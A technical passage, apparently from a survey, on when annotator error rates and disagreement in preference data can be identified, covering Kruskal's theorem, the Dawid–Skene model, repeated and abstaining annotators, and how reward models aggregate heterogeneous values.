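| Equally good | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The third row is the average of the first two, so the three rows are not linearly independent. Any two of them are linearly independent, so the Kruskal rank is 2. If annotators treat a tie exactly like a win for A, the third row repeats the first and the Kruskal rank falls to 1. The ordinary rank stays at 2, because it requires only that some pair of rows be independent.

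Liu and colleagues apply the theorem to label noise. The hidden variable is the true label, and the observations are labels from different annotators, who all share one transition matrix. They call a label informative if that matrix has full rank, so that its Kruskal rank is K. Three informative labels satisfy the condition, because 3K ≥ 2K + 2 whenever there are at least two possible labels. Two labels never satisfy it, because their Kruskal ranks sum to at most 2K and the condition requires at least 2K + 1. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so this alone doesn't prove that two labels are too few. The pair of explanations in the table above completes the proof.

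Other information can sometimes replace the third label. Walter and Irwig describe a design in which two annotators judge two batches of items. Each batch gives three free frequencies, so the two batches give six, which equals the number of unknowns (four error rates and the share of true A's in each batch). The share of true A's must differ between the batches, and each annotator's error rates must be the same in both. A developer could use the design on two sets of factual comparisons, but it is doubtful that error rates would stay the same if one batch were factual and the other were about family duties.

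### Why some results ask for more than three

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, treat the labels on an item as draws from a mixture of C distributions, one per class, and show that the model is identifiable if and only if each item has at least 2C − 1 labels. This stricter requirement means three labels per item for two classes, five for three, and 1,999 for an image collection with 1,000 classes.

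The two results differ because Liu and colleagues assume a full-rank matrix and Nguyen, Do and Carneiro do not. With two classes, the assumption rules out very little, because each row of the matrix adds up to 1 and two such rows are linearly independent unless they are identical. Both results then require three labels. With three or more classes, one row can be a weighted average of the others even if all the rows differ, as in the matrix with ties. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro object that it is unclear what full rank requires of an annotator. In the example with ties, it requires annotators not to break ties at random.

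Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, connect the two results. If all n labels on an item share a matrix of Kruskal rank k, Kruskal's condition becomes

$$(k-1)\,n \;\ge\; 2K - 1$$

At full rank, k equals K and three labels are enough. When k is 2, 2K − 1 labels are needed. With ten classes, the minimum is 3 labels for k = 10, 7 for k = 4 and 19 for k = 2. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that with any fewer labels, some mixture of that rank is not identifiable. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, had already proved the 2K − 1 case for observations of any kind.

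This matters for preference data because a forced choice between A and B has only two outcomes, so k can never exceed 2. If there are two kinds of item, "A is better" and "B is better", each item needs at least three labels. If some items are toss-ups, there are three kinds, and each item needs at least five labels.

Suppose A is better on 40% of items, B is better on another 40%, and the remaining 20% are toss-ups, where each annotator is equally likely to choose A or B. On items that have a better answer, annotators err 10% of the time. With three labels per item, the votes have exactly the same distribution as if there were no toss-ups and annotators erred 14.2% of the time on every item. In both cases, all three annotators agree on 63.4% of items. A researcher who assumes that every item has a better answer will therefore estimate an error rate of 14.2%, and nothing in the votes will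 show that the assumption is wrong.

With a fourth label, the two explanations begin to give different results. All four annotators agree on 55.0% of items if there are toss-ups and on 54.2% if there are not. A researcher would need more than ten thousand items to tell these figures apart reliably. The three-label theorem assumes that the number of possible true labels is known. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher show that with four labels and linearly independent rows, no explanation with more possible true labels fits the data either.

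### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model is the classic way to use several annotators. It gives each annotator a separate transition matrix and assumes that labels are conditionally independent given the true label. According to Walter and Irwig, in the original data, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them did so three times. The model has 63 unknowns for these data: 12 error rates for each anaesthetist and three for the shares of the four grades.

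Dawid and Skene estimate them with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the true labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Make a first guess at each item's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how often each annotator gave each label to items of each true class, and how common each class is.
3. Use these rates to compute the probability of each possible true label for every item.
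4. Repeat the second and third steps, counting an item that is 78% likely to be A as 0.78 of an A and 0.22 of a B, until the estimates stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that make the data most probable. In most preference datasets, annotators skip some items, and the model extends easily to such data, according to the user's guide to Stan, a programming language for statistical models.

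Suppose A and B are equally common, annotator 1 is right 95% of the time, and annotators 2 and 3 are right 70% of the time. Annotator 1 votes for A and the others for B. The probability of these votes is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 if A is truly better and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if B is. The model therefore gives A a probability of 0.0855/0.11, or 78%, even though two of the three annotators voted for B.

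The figure of 95% can only come from how annotator 1's labels agree with other people's across the dataset. Walter and Irwig illustrate the risk with chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Reader 2 saw it in 59 men in whom neither colleague did, against 23 such men for reader 1 and 21 for reader 3. The model estimated these error rates:

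| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports thickening where there is none | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Misses thickening that is there | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

Reader 2 looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that this reader may have used different criteria, or that readers 1 and 3 may have made the same mistakes. Three readers give seven unknowns and seven free frequencies, so no data were left over to test the model. An annotator whose preferences differ from everyone else's could look inaccurate for the same reasons.

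### Items that don't fit the usual pattern

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same on every item. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024) relax this assumption in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*. In their model, each annotator has one matrix of error rates that applies to all but a minority of items, the outliers. They prove that labels from a single annotator are not enough to identify the outliers, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can fit all of that annotator's labels perfectly, including the distorted ones, without treating any item as an outlier.

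Several annotators make the distortion visible. Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever response is better. If an item's true label is A with probability η, their chances of voting for A are

$$(0.1 + 0.8\eta,\;\; 0.2 + 0.6\eta,\;\; 0.3 + 0.4\eta)$$

As η goes from 0 to 1, these points trace a straight line from (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.8, 0.7). An item with chances of (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) lies far from the line because the second annotator behaves unusually on it. If we had only the first annotator, the item would look like an ordinary one that is truly A, because its chance would be 0.9.

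Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method finds exactly the outliers if these lie off the line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), make up less than half of the items, and are distorted enough to stand out from estimation error. The researcher must also supply an upper limit on the number of outliers, and setting it too high means discarding some normal items. To recover the matrices and the true classifier as well, one version of the theorem requires, for each class, an item close to an anchor point and an annotator who gives that label to almost all items in the class and almost no others. A second version replaces both requirements with a condition on how widely the normal items are spread, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit.

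In experiments with human labels, the method did better than the 11 alternatives tested. Its classifier was 93.7% accurate, against 81.1% for the next best, on 2,514 images that 100 annotators had labelled with an average error rate of 43%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 images with three annotators and error rates of about 18%, where the accuracies were 92.1% and 90.1%. The example images with high outlier scores tended to be blurred, cluttered or otherwise confusing.

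In a mostly factual preference dataset, the care-home question might well be an outlier. An annotator who usually agrees with the others on facts could disagree with them here. The method would fit a separate correction for this item, so the vote would do little to lower the annotator's estimated accuracy. That is better than counting the vote as a routine error, but the correction doesn't show whether the annotator made a mistake or held a different view. And if most items are contested in this way, there is no usual pattern from which a single item can differ.

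### Who counts as wrong

None of these results determines which label is which. In the first example of this section, annotators vote for A 80% of the time on 70% of items and 20% of the time on the rest. These votes fit two explanations equally well. The more natural one is that the 70% are truly A and annotators err 20% of the time, and the other is that those items are truly B and annotators err 80% of the time. With K possible labels there are K! such relabellings, so three labels give six. The same problem arises if annotators may abstain or name several possible labels. Yu, Ding and Bach (2022) prove in *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* that a model of such data is identifiable apart from exceptional cases, but again only up to swapping the labels.

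Researchers usually settle the matter by assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong. This is uncontroversial for photographs of cats and dogs, and anyone can check it by looking at a few of them. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu recommend such a check, but in their experiments they reported each method's accuracy under the most favourable relabelling. A value question offers nothing comparable to inspect, so the assumption amounts to saying that the majority is right.

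Suppose 100 annotators judge many dilemmas like the care-home question. Seventy always choose the safer response, thirty always choose the one that respects the person's wishes, and nobody picks a response by mistake. Each type of response appears as A half of the time. Dawid and Skene's model will separate the two groups perfectly. If it starts from the majority vote, it will give the seventy an error rate of 0% and the thirty 100%. The votes are exactly as probable under the reverse solution, in which the thirty are always right, as they are under this one.

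An error rate of 100% should make a researcher suspicious, because someone who clicks at random is wrong only half the time. To be wrong every time, an annotator has to know which response the majority will choose. The model's estimate therefore reflects a viewpoint, and only the term "error rate" is misleading.

A model that estimates a single error rate for each annotator can give the same rate to someone with minority values and someone careless. Suppose 20% of the items are value questions, the rest are factual, and every annotator slips 5% of the time. An annotator with the minority's values then disagrees with the majority on 5% of the factual items and 95% of the value questions. If the model treats the majority's answer as correct, it estimates this annotator's error rate at 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%. A careless annotator who slips on 23% of all items gets the same estimate, so the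 model discounts both annotators' votes equally. Fitting the model separately to factual items and value questions would distinguish the two annotators, but only if the researcher knows in advance which items are which.

### Mistakes that annotators share

Treating agreement as evidence of accuracy assumes that votes are conditionally independent given the true label. Suppose A is truly better in half of the items. On 15% of all items, a common false belief makes the worse response look better to everyone, and each annotator also slips independently 10% of the time. Annotators are actually wrong 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 22% of the time. The three-label method will estimate the error rate at 10%, because the votes are conditionally independent given which response *looks* better, and the method takes that as the true label. Adding any number of annotators with the same false belief won't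 expose the mistake.

Walter and Irwig expect shared errors to be common in medicine, because clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. Annotators also tend to go wrong on the same cases when some are obvious and others borderline. These shared errors make the estimated error rates too low. They can also make a dissenter look worse than the people who share an error, which is one possible explanation for reader 2.

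Four or more annotators allow a partial check. Four annotators give 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six to test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that the test often misses real dependence and that a poor fit can have other causes. The test would not detect any dependence in the example above, because the votes fit the independence model perfectly.

Extra labels from machines are especially likely to share errors. Liu and colleagues caution that adding artificial labels from separately trained networks will probably make the labels dependent, because the networks are trained similarly. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro generate most of their 2C − 1 labels from each item's nearest neighbours. This avoids the cost of hundreds of human labels per image, but adds no information about how different people would judge the same item.

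### Why a single item is not enough

Liu and colleagues state the three-label theorem for a single item, but using it to solve the problem of instance-dependent noise would require knowing each item's full distribution of label triples. An item with three annotators supplies only one triple. To learn the distribution from that item alone, a researcher would have to redraw its true label many times and collect three labels for each draw. This is impossible for an item such as a photograph of a cat, because its true label is fixed.

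Adding annotators doesn't solve this problem. Suppose thousands of people answer the care-home question independently and 70% choose A. Then 49% of pairs (0.7²) and 34.3% of triples (0.7³) will unanimously choose A. Both figures follow from the 70%, so neither adds information. In the terms used earlier, v is zero.

Researchers therefore pool triples from many items and assume that those items share a transition matrix. A method meant to estimate a separate matrix for every item then needs the same restriction as single-label methods, at least within each group of items. Pooling works well for comparisons between right and wrong sums, but less well for moral dilemmas, where the share of dissenters and their reasons may change from one dilemma to the next.

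The view of the person answering does vary across the answers to the care-home question. Three labels share one draw of that hidden variable when they come from the same annotator, and Kruskal's theorem applies to those labels too.

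## What anonymous votes hide, and what repeats and abstentions reveal

Asking one annotator several times is different from asking several annotators once. Saravanan and colleagues work out what each approach can reveal about a single item. Their model has no scores and no reward function. An annotator who sees the item may prefer A, prefer B, or have no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and being unable to compare the two. The annotator's viewpoint z stays the same each time but sets only the probability of each reaction, so one person can still answer differently on different days.

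Two numbers describe an annotator on a given item. One is a(z), the probability of having no preference. The other is m(z), the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, which we can call the annotator's lean. Someone who always prefers A has a lean of 1. Someone who picks A nine times in ten and B the tenth time has a lean of 0.8, whether the tenth answer is a slip or a change of mood. Three quantities then summarise the population:

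$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}[m(z)], \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(z)]$$

The mean preference μ is the average lean. The persistent disagreement τ measures how much the lean varies across annotators, so it is zero if everyone has the same lean, no matter how much each person's answers vary. The no-preference share α is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator has no preference.

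Most preference datasets consist of anonymous forced choices. Nobody can tell which votes came from the same person, and every annotator has to pick a side. Saravanan and colleagues assume that annotators without a preference toss a fair coin. Their votes then cancel out on average, which gives

$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

The 70% vote for A on the care-home question therefore means μ is 0.4. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so we could learn only μ from votes of this kind, even with an unlimited number of them.

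### Four populations behind one vote

At least four quite different populations would produce a 70–30 vote:

- Waverers: everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, every time.
- Two camps: 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B.
- Undecided majority: 40% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and 60% have no preference.
- Camps with slips: 75% favour A, 25% favour B, and everyone picks the wrong response 10% of the time.

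In the undecided-majority case, 40% of people prefer A and vote for it, and the other 60% toss a coin, which brings A's share to 70%. In the case of camps with slips, 75% prefer A, 25% prefer B, and everyone votes against their preference 10% of the time, so A's share is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is also 70%.

The thirty votes for B come from different people in each case. With two camps, they come from a minority with a settled preference for B. With an undecided majority, they come from people who have no preference. With waverers, anyone might have cast them. In the camps with slips, an average of 22.5 come from people who favour B and 7.5 from people who favour A but voted for B by mistake.

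Measuring agreement between annotators, a common check on data quality, doesn't help tell the four populations apart. In each one, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

### How much the votes leave open

Saravanan and colleagues also determine exactly which values of τ and α are compatible with a given μ. They are all the pairs of non-negative numbers that satisfy

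$$|\mu| + \alpha \le 1, \qquad \mu^2 + \tau + \alpha \le 1$$

For the care-home vote, α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α.

The upper limits hold because an annotator who has no preference with probability a can have a lean m of at most 1 − a in either direction. Averaging over annotators gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since |m| is at most 1, m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a. The average of m² is τ + μ², so τ + μ² ≤ 1 − α.

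The proof that every pair within the limits is possible uses two populations with the same μ and α. In the first, all annotators are alike, with lean μ and probability α of having no preference, so τ is zero. In the second, each annotator always reacts the same way. A share α never has a preference, (1 − α + μ)/2 always prefer A and (1 − α − μ)/2 always prefer B, so τ is at its upper limit. Mixing the two populations in different proportions gives every value of τ in between without changing μ or α. With μ = 0.4 and α = 0, the first population is the waverers and the second is the two camps.

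No statistical test on anonymous votes can therefore distinguish these populations. Suppose a test returns "two camps" with probability 80% when there really are two camps. The waverers' votes have exactly the same distribution, so the test also returns "two camps" with probability 80% for them. It is wrong 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. For any test, the two error rates add up to 100%, so the larger is at least 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. For the same reason, if a developer should personalise the model for one population and clean the labels for the other, no rule based on anonymous votes can reliably make the right choice for both.

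Neither a better model nor votes on other items can solve this problem. The theorem doesn't restrict how an annotator's lean on one item relates to their lean on another, so the proof can change the population assumed to be behind the care-home question without changing the votes on any other item. An analyst can avoid the impossibility by assuming some link between items, as the methods for single labels do, but the answer then depends on that assumption, which the votes cannot confirm.

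People without a preference may not choose like a fair coin. If they favour one side by an unknown amount, even μ is no longer identifiable, and the same 70% vote is compatible with any μ from −0.3 to 0.7. At the lower end, nobody prefers A, 30% of annotators prefer B, and the other 70% have no preference and click the left-hand response, which happens to be A. A developer can correct for this habit by randomizing which response appears on the left each time, which makes a habitual left-clicker equivalent to a fair coin. Randomizing the position doesn't correct for people who settle a tie by choosing the longer response.

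### Asking the same annotator again

A repeat puts the same item to the same annotator a second time. To see what it adds, score a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. The product of two votes is then +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Each vote from an annotator with lean m averages m, so if the two votes are independent given the annotator's viewpoint, their product averages m². Over the whole population, the product of an annotator's two votes Y₁ and Y₂ averages μ² + τ. The product of votes from two different annotators averages only μ². The difference is the covariance of the repeats:

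$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2] - \mu^2 = \mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)$$

The probability of disagreement is half of one minus the average product. For different annotators and for the same annotator it is therefore

$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

An analyst can thus find τ by doubling the gap between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator gives two different answers. Repeats separate the four populations:

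| Population | τ | α | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives two different answers | One annotator chooses B twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waverers | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% | 9% |
| Two camps | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% | 30% |
| Undecided majority | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% | 15% |
| Camps with slips | 0.48 | 0 | 42% | 18% | 21% |

With one further assumption, repeats also give the slip rate. Suppose annotators fall into two camps that slip at the same rate e. Every lean is then either 1 − 2e or −(1 − 2e), and its square is the same for everyone, so

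$$1-2e = \sqrt{\mu^2+\tau}$$

For the camps with slips, the right-hand side is √(0.16 + 0.48) = 0.8, which gives a slip rate e of 10%. If p is the share who favour A, then μ = (2p − 1)(1 − 2e). Dividing μ = 0.4 by 0.8 gives 2p − 1 = 0.5, so 75% favour A.

The analyst can now say something about individual votes. An annotator who votes for B once favours B with probability

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1} = 0.75$$

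If someone votes for B twice, the probability that they favour B is (0.25 × 0.81) / (0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.01), or about 96%. If they vote once each way, it is 25%, the same as the share of people who favour B. If the people who favour B have reasons for it and understand the task and the facts, these are also the probabilities that a vote for B is a principled minority judgment.

Only the estimate of τ requires no assumptions about camps. Consider a population in which 40% always choose A, 17% always choose B, and the remaining 43% behave like the waverers. It has the same μ and τ as the camps with slips, and the same pattern of repeats, with B chosen twice 21% of the time. But someone who votes for B twice is a firm supporter of B with probability 0.82 in this population, compared with 0.96 in the camps with slips. A third answer from each person can't distinguish the two populations,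 because all three answers agree 73% of the time in both. A fourth can, because all four agree 65.6% of the time in the camps with slips and 67.8% in the population with waverers.

Even τ depends on an annotator's two answers being independent given the viewpoint. Annotators who remember their first answer may give it again. If the waverers did this half the time, they would contradict themselves on 21% of repeats instead of 42%, and the analyst would calculate a τ of 0.42. The two-camp formula would then give a 24% minority and a 12% slip rate, even though the population has no stable disagreement.

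Saravanan and colleagues also do not equate τ with a difference in values, because τ includes any stable difference between annotators, such as how they read the instructions. If all thirty dissenters in the two camps wrongly believed that the law forbids the move, τ would still be 0.84.

### Letting annotators abstain

Someone with no preference who has to choose looks just like someone who wavers evenly between A and B, so an analyst who relies on repeats alone can badly misread the undecided majority. Its repeats give a τ of 0.24, so the two-camp formula gives 1 − 2e = √0.40 ≈ 0.63 and a slip rate of 18%. Dividing μ by 0.63 gives 0.63 again, so the analyst would conclude that 82% favour A and 18% favour B, even though nobody in the population prefers B. A developer might then build a personalised model for the supposed minority.

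If annotators can choose "no preference", the share who do is α, and the difference between the shares for A and B is still μ. In the undecided majority, 40% would choose A, nobody would choose B and 60% would abstain, so the apparent minority for B disappears.

Abstentions can't replace repeats, though. In the other three populations, nobody abstains and votes still split 70–30, but τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. Conversely, if repeats show that τ is 0.48, α could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.36. Determining μ, τ and α together requires both kinds of data.

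This assumes that annotators abstain exactly when they have no preference. Someone who abstains to save effort inflates α, and someone who thinks abstaining looks lazy will keep choosing at random. A single abstain button also mixes people who find A and B equally good with people who cannot compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button reveals only the combined share of these two groups, while separate buttons reveal the share of each.

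If annotators can also abstain on the repeat, the analyst learns whether abstaining is a stable trait. In the undecided majority case, the same 60% abstain both times. Suppose instead that every annotator has a 40% chance of preferring A and a 60% chance of having no preference each time they are asked. The first round of answers would look the same, but only 36% of annotators would abstain twice. Repeating the question also shows whether people who tend to abstain lean towards A or B when they do choose.

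Saravanan and colleagues use these quantities to choose an action for each item. Their rule is to ask for richer feedback or have the system abstain if α is above a threshold, personalise if α is low but τ is high, and treat the disagreement as noise if both are low. They tested the rule on 360 simulated items, a third of them suited to each action. With anonymous votes alone, the baseline was to treat every item as noise, which is right a third of the time. Adding repeats identified the items with persistent disagreement but could not distinguish undecided annotators from noise, while adding only abstentions could not separate noise from persistent disagreement. Using both reliably identified the right action for all three kinds of item.

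The simulated annotators came from the constructions in the proofs, so the experiment checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about how real people behave. The rule also gives each item only one action. It would recommend personalising for the camps with slips, even though a quarter of the votes for B there are mistakes that still need correcting.

### Why the three-label theorem does not rescue anonymous votes

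Two results seem to contradict each other. By the theorem based on Kruskal's work, three informative labels per item are enough to identify error rates, but even a million anonymous votes on the care-home question identify only μ.

The theorem requires the three labels to share a hidden variable, such as the photograph's true label when three annotators label the same photograph. Three anonymous annotators answer the same care-home question, but each brings a separate viewpoint. Their votes are independent draws from the same 70–30 distribution in each of the four populations, however many annotators there are.

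Three answers from one annotator all reflect the same viewpoint, so the calculation for three labels now works on a single item. In the camps with slips, an annotator's chance t of choosing A is either 0.9 or 0.1. The first answer is A 70% of the time, the first two are both A 61%, and all three are A 54.7%. These figures give a variance v of 0.61 − 0.7² = 0.12 and a skew s of −0.048. If the two values of t are 0.7 + u and 0.7 − w, then u − w = s/v = −0.4 and uw = v = 0.12, so u is 0.2 and w is 0.6. This recovers the chances of 0.9 and 0.1 and the share of annotators who favour A, w/(u + w) = 75%.

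The variance v is τ/4 because t = (1 + m)/2. Among the waverers, v is zero, so there are no camps for the method to find.

A third forced answer from each annotator removes the need to assume that both camps make mistakes equally often. It also corrects the misreading of the undecided majority. The same calculation now gives 40% who always choose A and 60% who choose A half of the time, so no minority favours B. Only abstentions can show whether those 60% have no preference or form a new one each time, however often they answer. If there may be three kinds of annotator, such as firm supporters of A, firm supporters of B and waverers, the general requirement rises to five answers, as it did for items that may be toss-ups.

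The answers can be to different questions. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* applies Kruskal's theorem to noisy labels for three different classes on one image. The three labels determine the error rates for one class if the other two labels are independent of each other given that class's true label. By analogy, three different dilemmas could replace three repeats of one dilemma if the annotator's viewpoint were the only thing linking the answers. This would avoid annotators remembering their earlier answers, but it requires one viewpoint to govern all three dilemmas.

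### What a reward model learns from pooled votes

Anonymous votes do determine μ for every pair of responses that annotators compared, and a reward model has to turn these separate results into scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry can match all of them exactly only if each response has a positive number h such that, for every pair A and B, the odds of A beating B are h(A)/h(B). One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing responses independently, for example by pairing the output of a good generator with that of a bad one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers.

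People with different values can easily break the condition. Suppose the care-home question has a third response, C, which suggests a trial stay, and 70% of annotators rank the responses A, C, B while the other 30% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats C, C beats B and A beats B, each by 70 to 30. But under Bradley–Terry, odds of 7 to 3 in each of the first two comparisons imply odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, in the last. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model in such a case gives the closest Bradley–Terry approximation as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. If all three pairs are equally common here, the fitted model gives 64% for A over C and for C over B, and 76% for A over B.

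This poor fit alone can't establish that there are two camps, because the votes would look the same if every annotator made a new random choice between the two rankings for each comparison, with a 70% chance of choosing A, C, B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context, such as annotators' values, affects the votes and all pairs are equally likely to appear, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another. This ranking doesn't directly account for how much people care. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, even though the information is a small inconvenience to the majority and very valuable to the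 minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. Repeats could show that the minority's preference is stable, but if every student answers consistently, repeats can't show how strong it is.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization and shows that the method can favour a response that few people want much. Its example has three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward. But if each reader's choices follow Bradley–Terry, a medium summary beats a long or a short one 50.3% of the time, so it comes first by Borda count.

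The ranking can also depend on which responses the developer chose to compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons, and for 136 they could change the top option. For half of those 306, shifting less than 23% of the comparison probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. A change in a reward model's ranking may therefore reflect a change in the comparisons rather than in anyone's values.

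Linking just two answers to the same person already helps. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimators cannot recover from anonymous data how much the reward gap between A and B varies across types of people. With linked answers, they estimate this variance as

$$V = \frac{P(AA) - P(A)^2}{\sigma'(\bar{\Delta})^2}$$

P(AA) is the probability that one person chooses A twice. The numerator is τ/4. The denominator converts the numerator from votes to rewards, using the slope σ′ of the Bradley–Terry curve at the average reward gap Δ̄. The training method takes Δ̄ from the language model being trained.

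Suppose the slips in the example with two camps are Bradley–Terry noise. A 10% slip rate then means that each annotator has a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favor of one response or the other. The average gap across annotators is 1.10, and the formula gives an estimated variance of 3.4, close to the true value of 3.6. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes would estimate a gap of 0.85.

The calculation uses annotators' consistency to measure how much they care. That is reasonable if they waver because they find the choice close. But if they waver only because they misclick 10% of the time, the formula assigns the same gap of 2.2 to someone who barely cares about the father's freedom and someone who thinks nothing matters more.

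## How stable real annotators' answers are when they are asked again

Annotators contradict themselves fairly often. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and about a quarter of the answers changed. They also searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for generated text have no such data on their human raters.

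### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Converse's 1964 work on non-attitudes used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If many people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1960 answers would have been further from the 1956 answers than the 1958 answers were. Converse concluded that a minority held fixed views on this question and everyone else answered more or less at random.

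Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague survey questions could produce the same instability among people with real opinions. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that most opinions were quite stable. An annotator who answers a question differently the second time may likewise have no real opinion, as Converse would argue, or may have a real opinion but find the question vague, as Achen would. The developer should offer a way to abstain in the first case and write a clearer question in the second.

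Another explanation, from psychology, is that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to Paul Slovic. Part of the evidence is that people sometimes choose A over B but then rate B higher on a numerical scale. On the care-home question, an annotator who has just read about a kitchen fire might put the father's safety first. A month later, after visiting a lonely relative in a home, the same annotator might put the father's wishes first. Neither answer is a slip, because the annotator has a reason for each.

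Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They want to distinguish this from non-attitudes and from answers that depend on wording or position. Asking the question again can't always do this, because someone with no opinion and someone pulled equally in both directions can give the same votes.

### Occasion noise and stable differences

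Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, divide the variation in professional judgments, such as prison sentences, into three parts. Level noise is the difference between judges who are harsher and more lenient on average. Stable pattern noise comes from judges who are consistently harsher than their colleagues on some kinds of case and more lenient on others. Occasion noise is the variation in how one judge would treat the same case on different days, depending on mood, tiredness or the previous case. The variances add up:

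$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{level}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pattern}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}$$

The variance of votes on a single item, scored +1 and −1 as before, splits in a similar way:

$$1-\mu^2 = \tau + \mathbb{E}[1-m(z)^2]$$

The left-hand side is the total variance of a vote. The persistent disagreement τ is the stable part, and the last term is occasion noise. For the camps with slips, the figures are 0.84 = 0.48 + 0.36, so 57% of the variance is stable. An analyst can calculate this share directly from how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator gives two different answers:

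$$\text{stable share} = \frac{D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{diff}}}$$

For the camps with slips, this is (42% − 18%)/42%, which is again 57%.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call all three parts noise because two judges shouldn't give the same defendant different sentences. For the care-home question, principled minority judgments would show up in the stable part, so a developer has reason to keep it.

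Single ratings can't separate stable patterns from noise that varies between occasions. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Everyone rated every prompt, so an analyst can see who is harsher on average. But each person rated each prompt only once, so if someone gave a prompt about privacy an unusually high score, an analyst can't tell whether that person would do so again. Annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits. Without repeat ratings, we can't tell how much of the remaining variance is stable and how much is noise.

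In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues used a similar split to evaluate classifiers. They estimated how consistent annotators were, inferred each annotator's stable opinion, and compared the classifier with each of those opinions instead of the majority label. In toxic comment detection, this lowered a classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier can therefore match the majority almost perfectly and still contradict many annotators' stable opinions. But if no annotator labeled the same item twice, any estimate of consistency depends on an assumption about how a person's answers to different items are related. Gordon and colleagues' 2022 follow-up, *Jury Learning*, predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets a developer choose whose votes to count.

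### How to run a repeat

If the repeat comes too soon, annotators may simply remember their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items in between and using a different session where possible. For a more thorough check, they suggest waiting one to two weeks. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, 41 gave enough information to work out the delay, and most of those repeated items within the same session.

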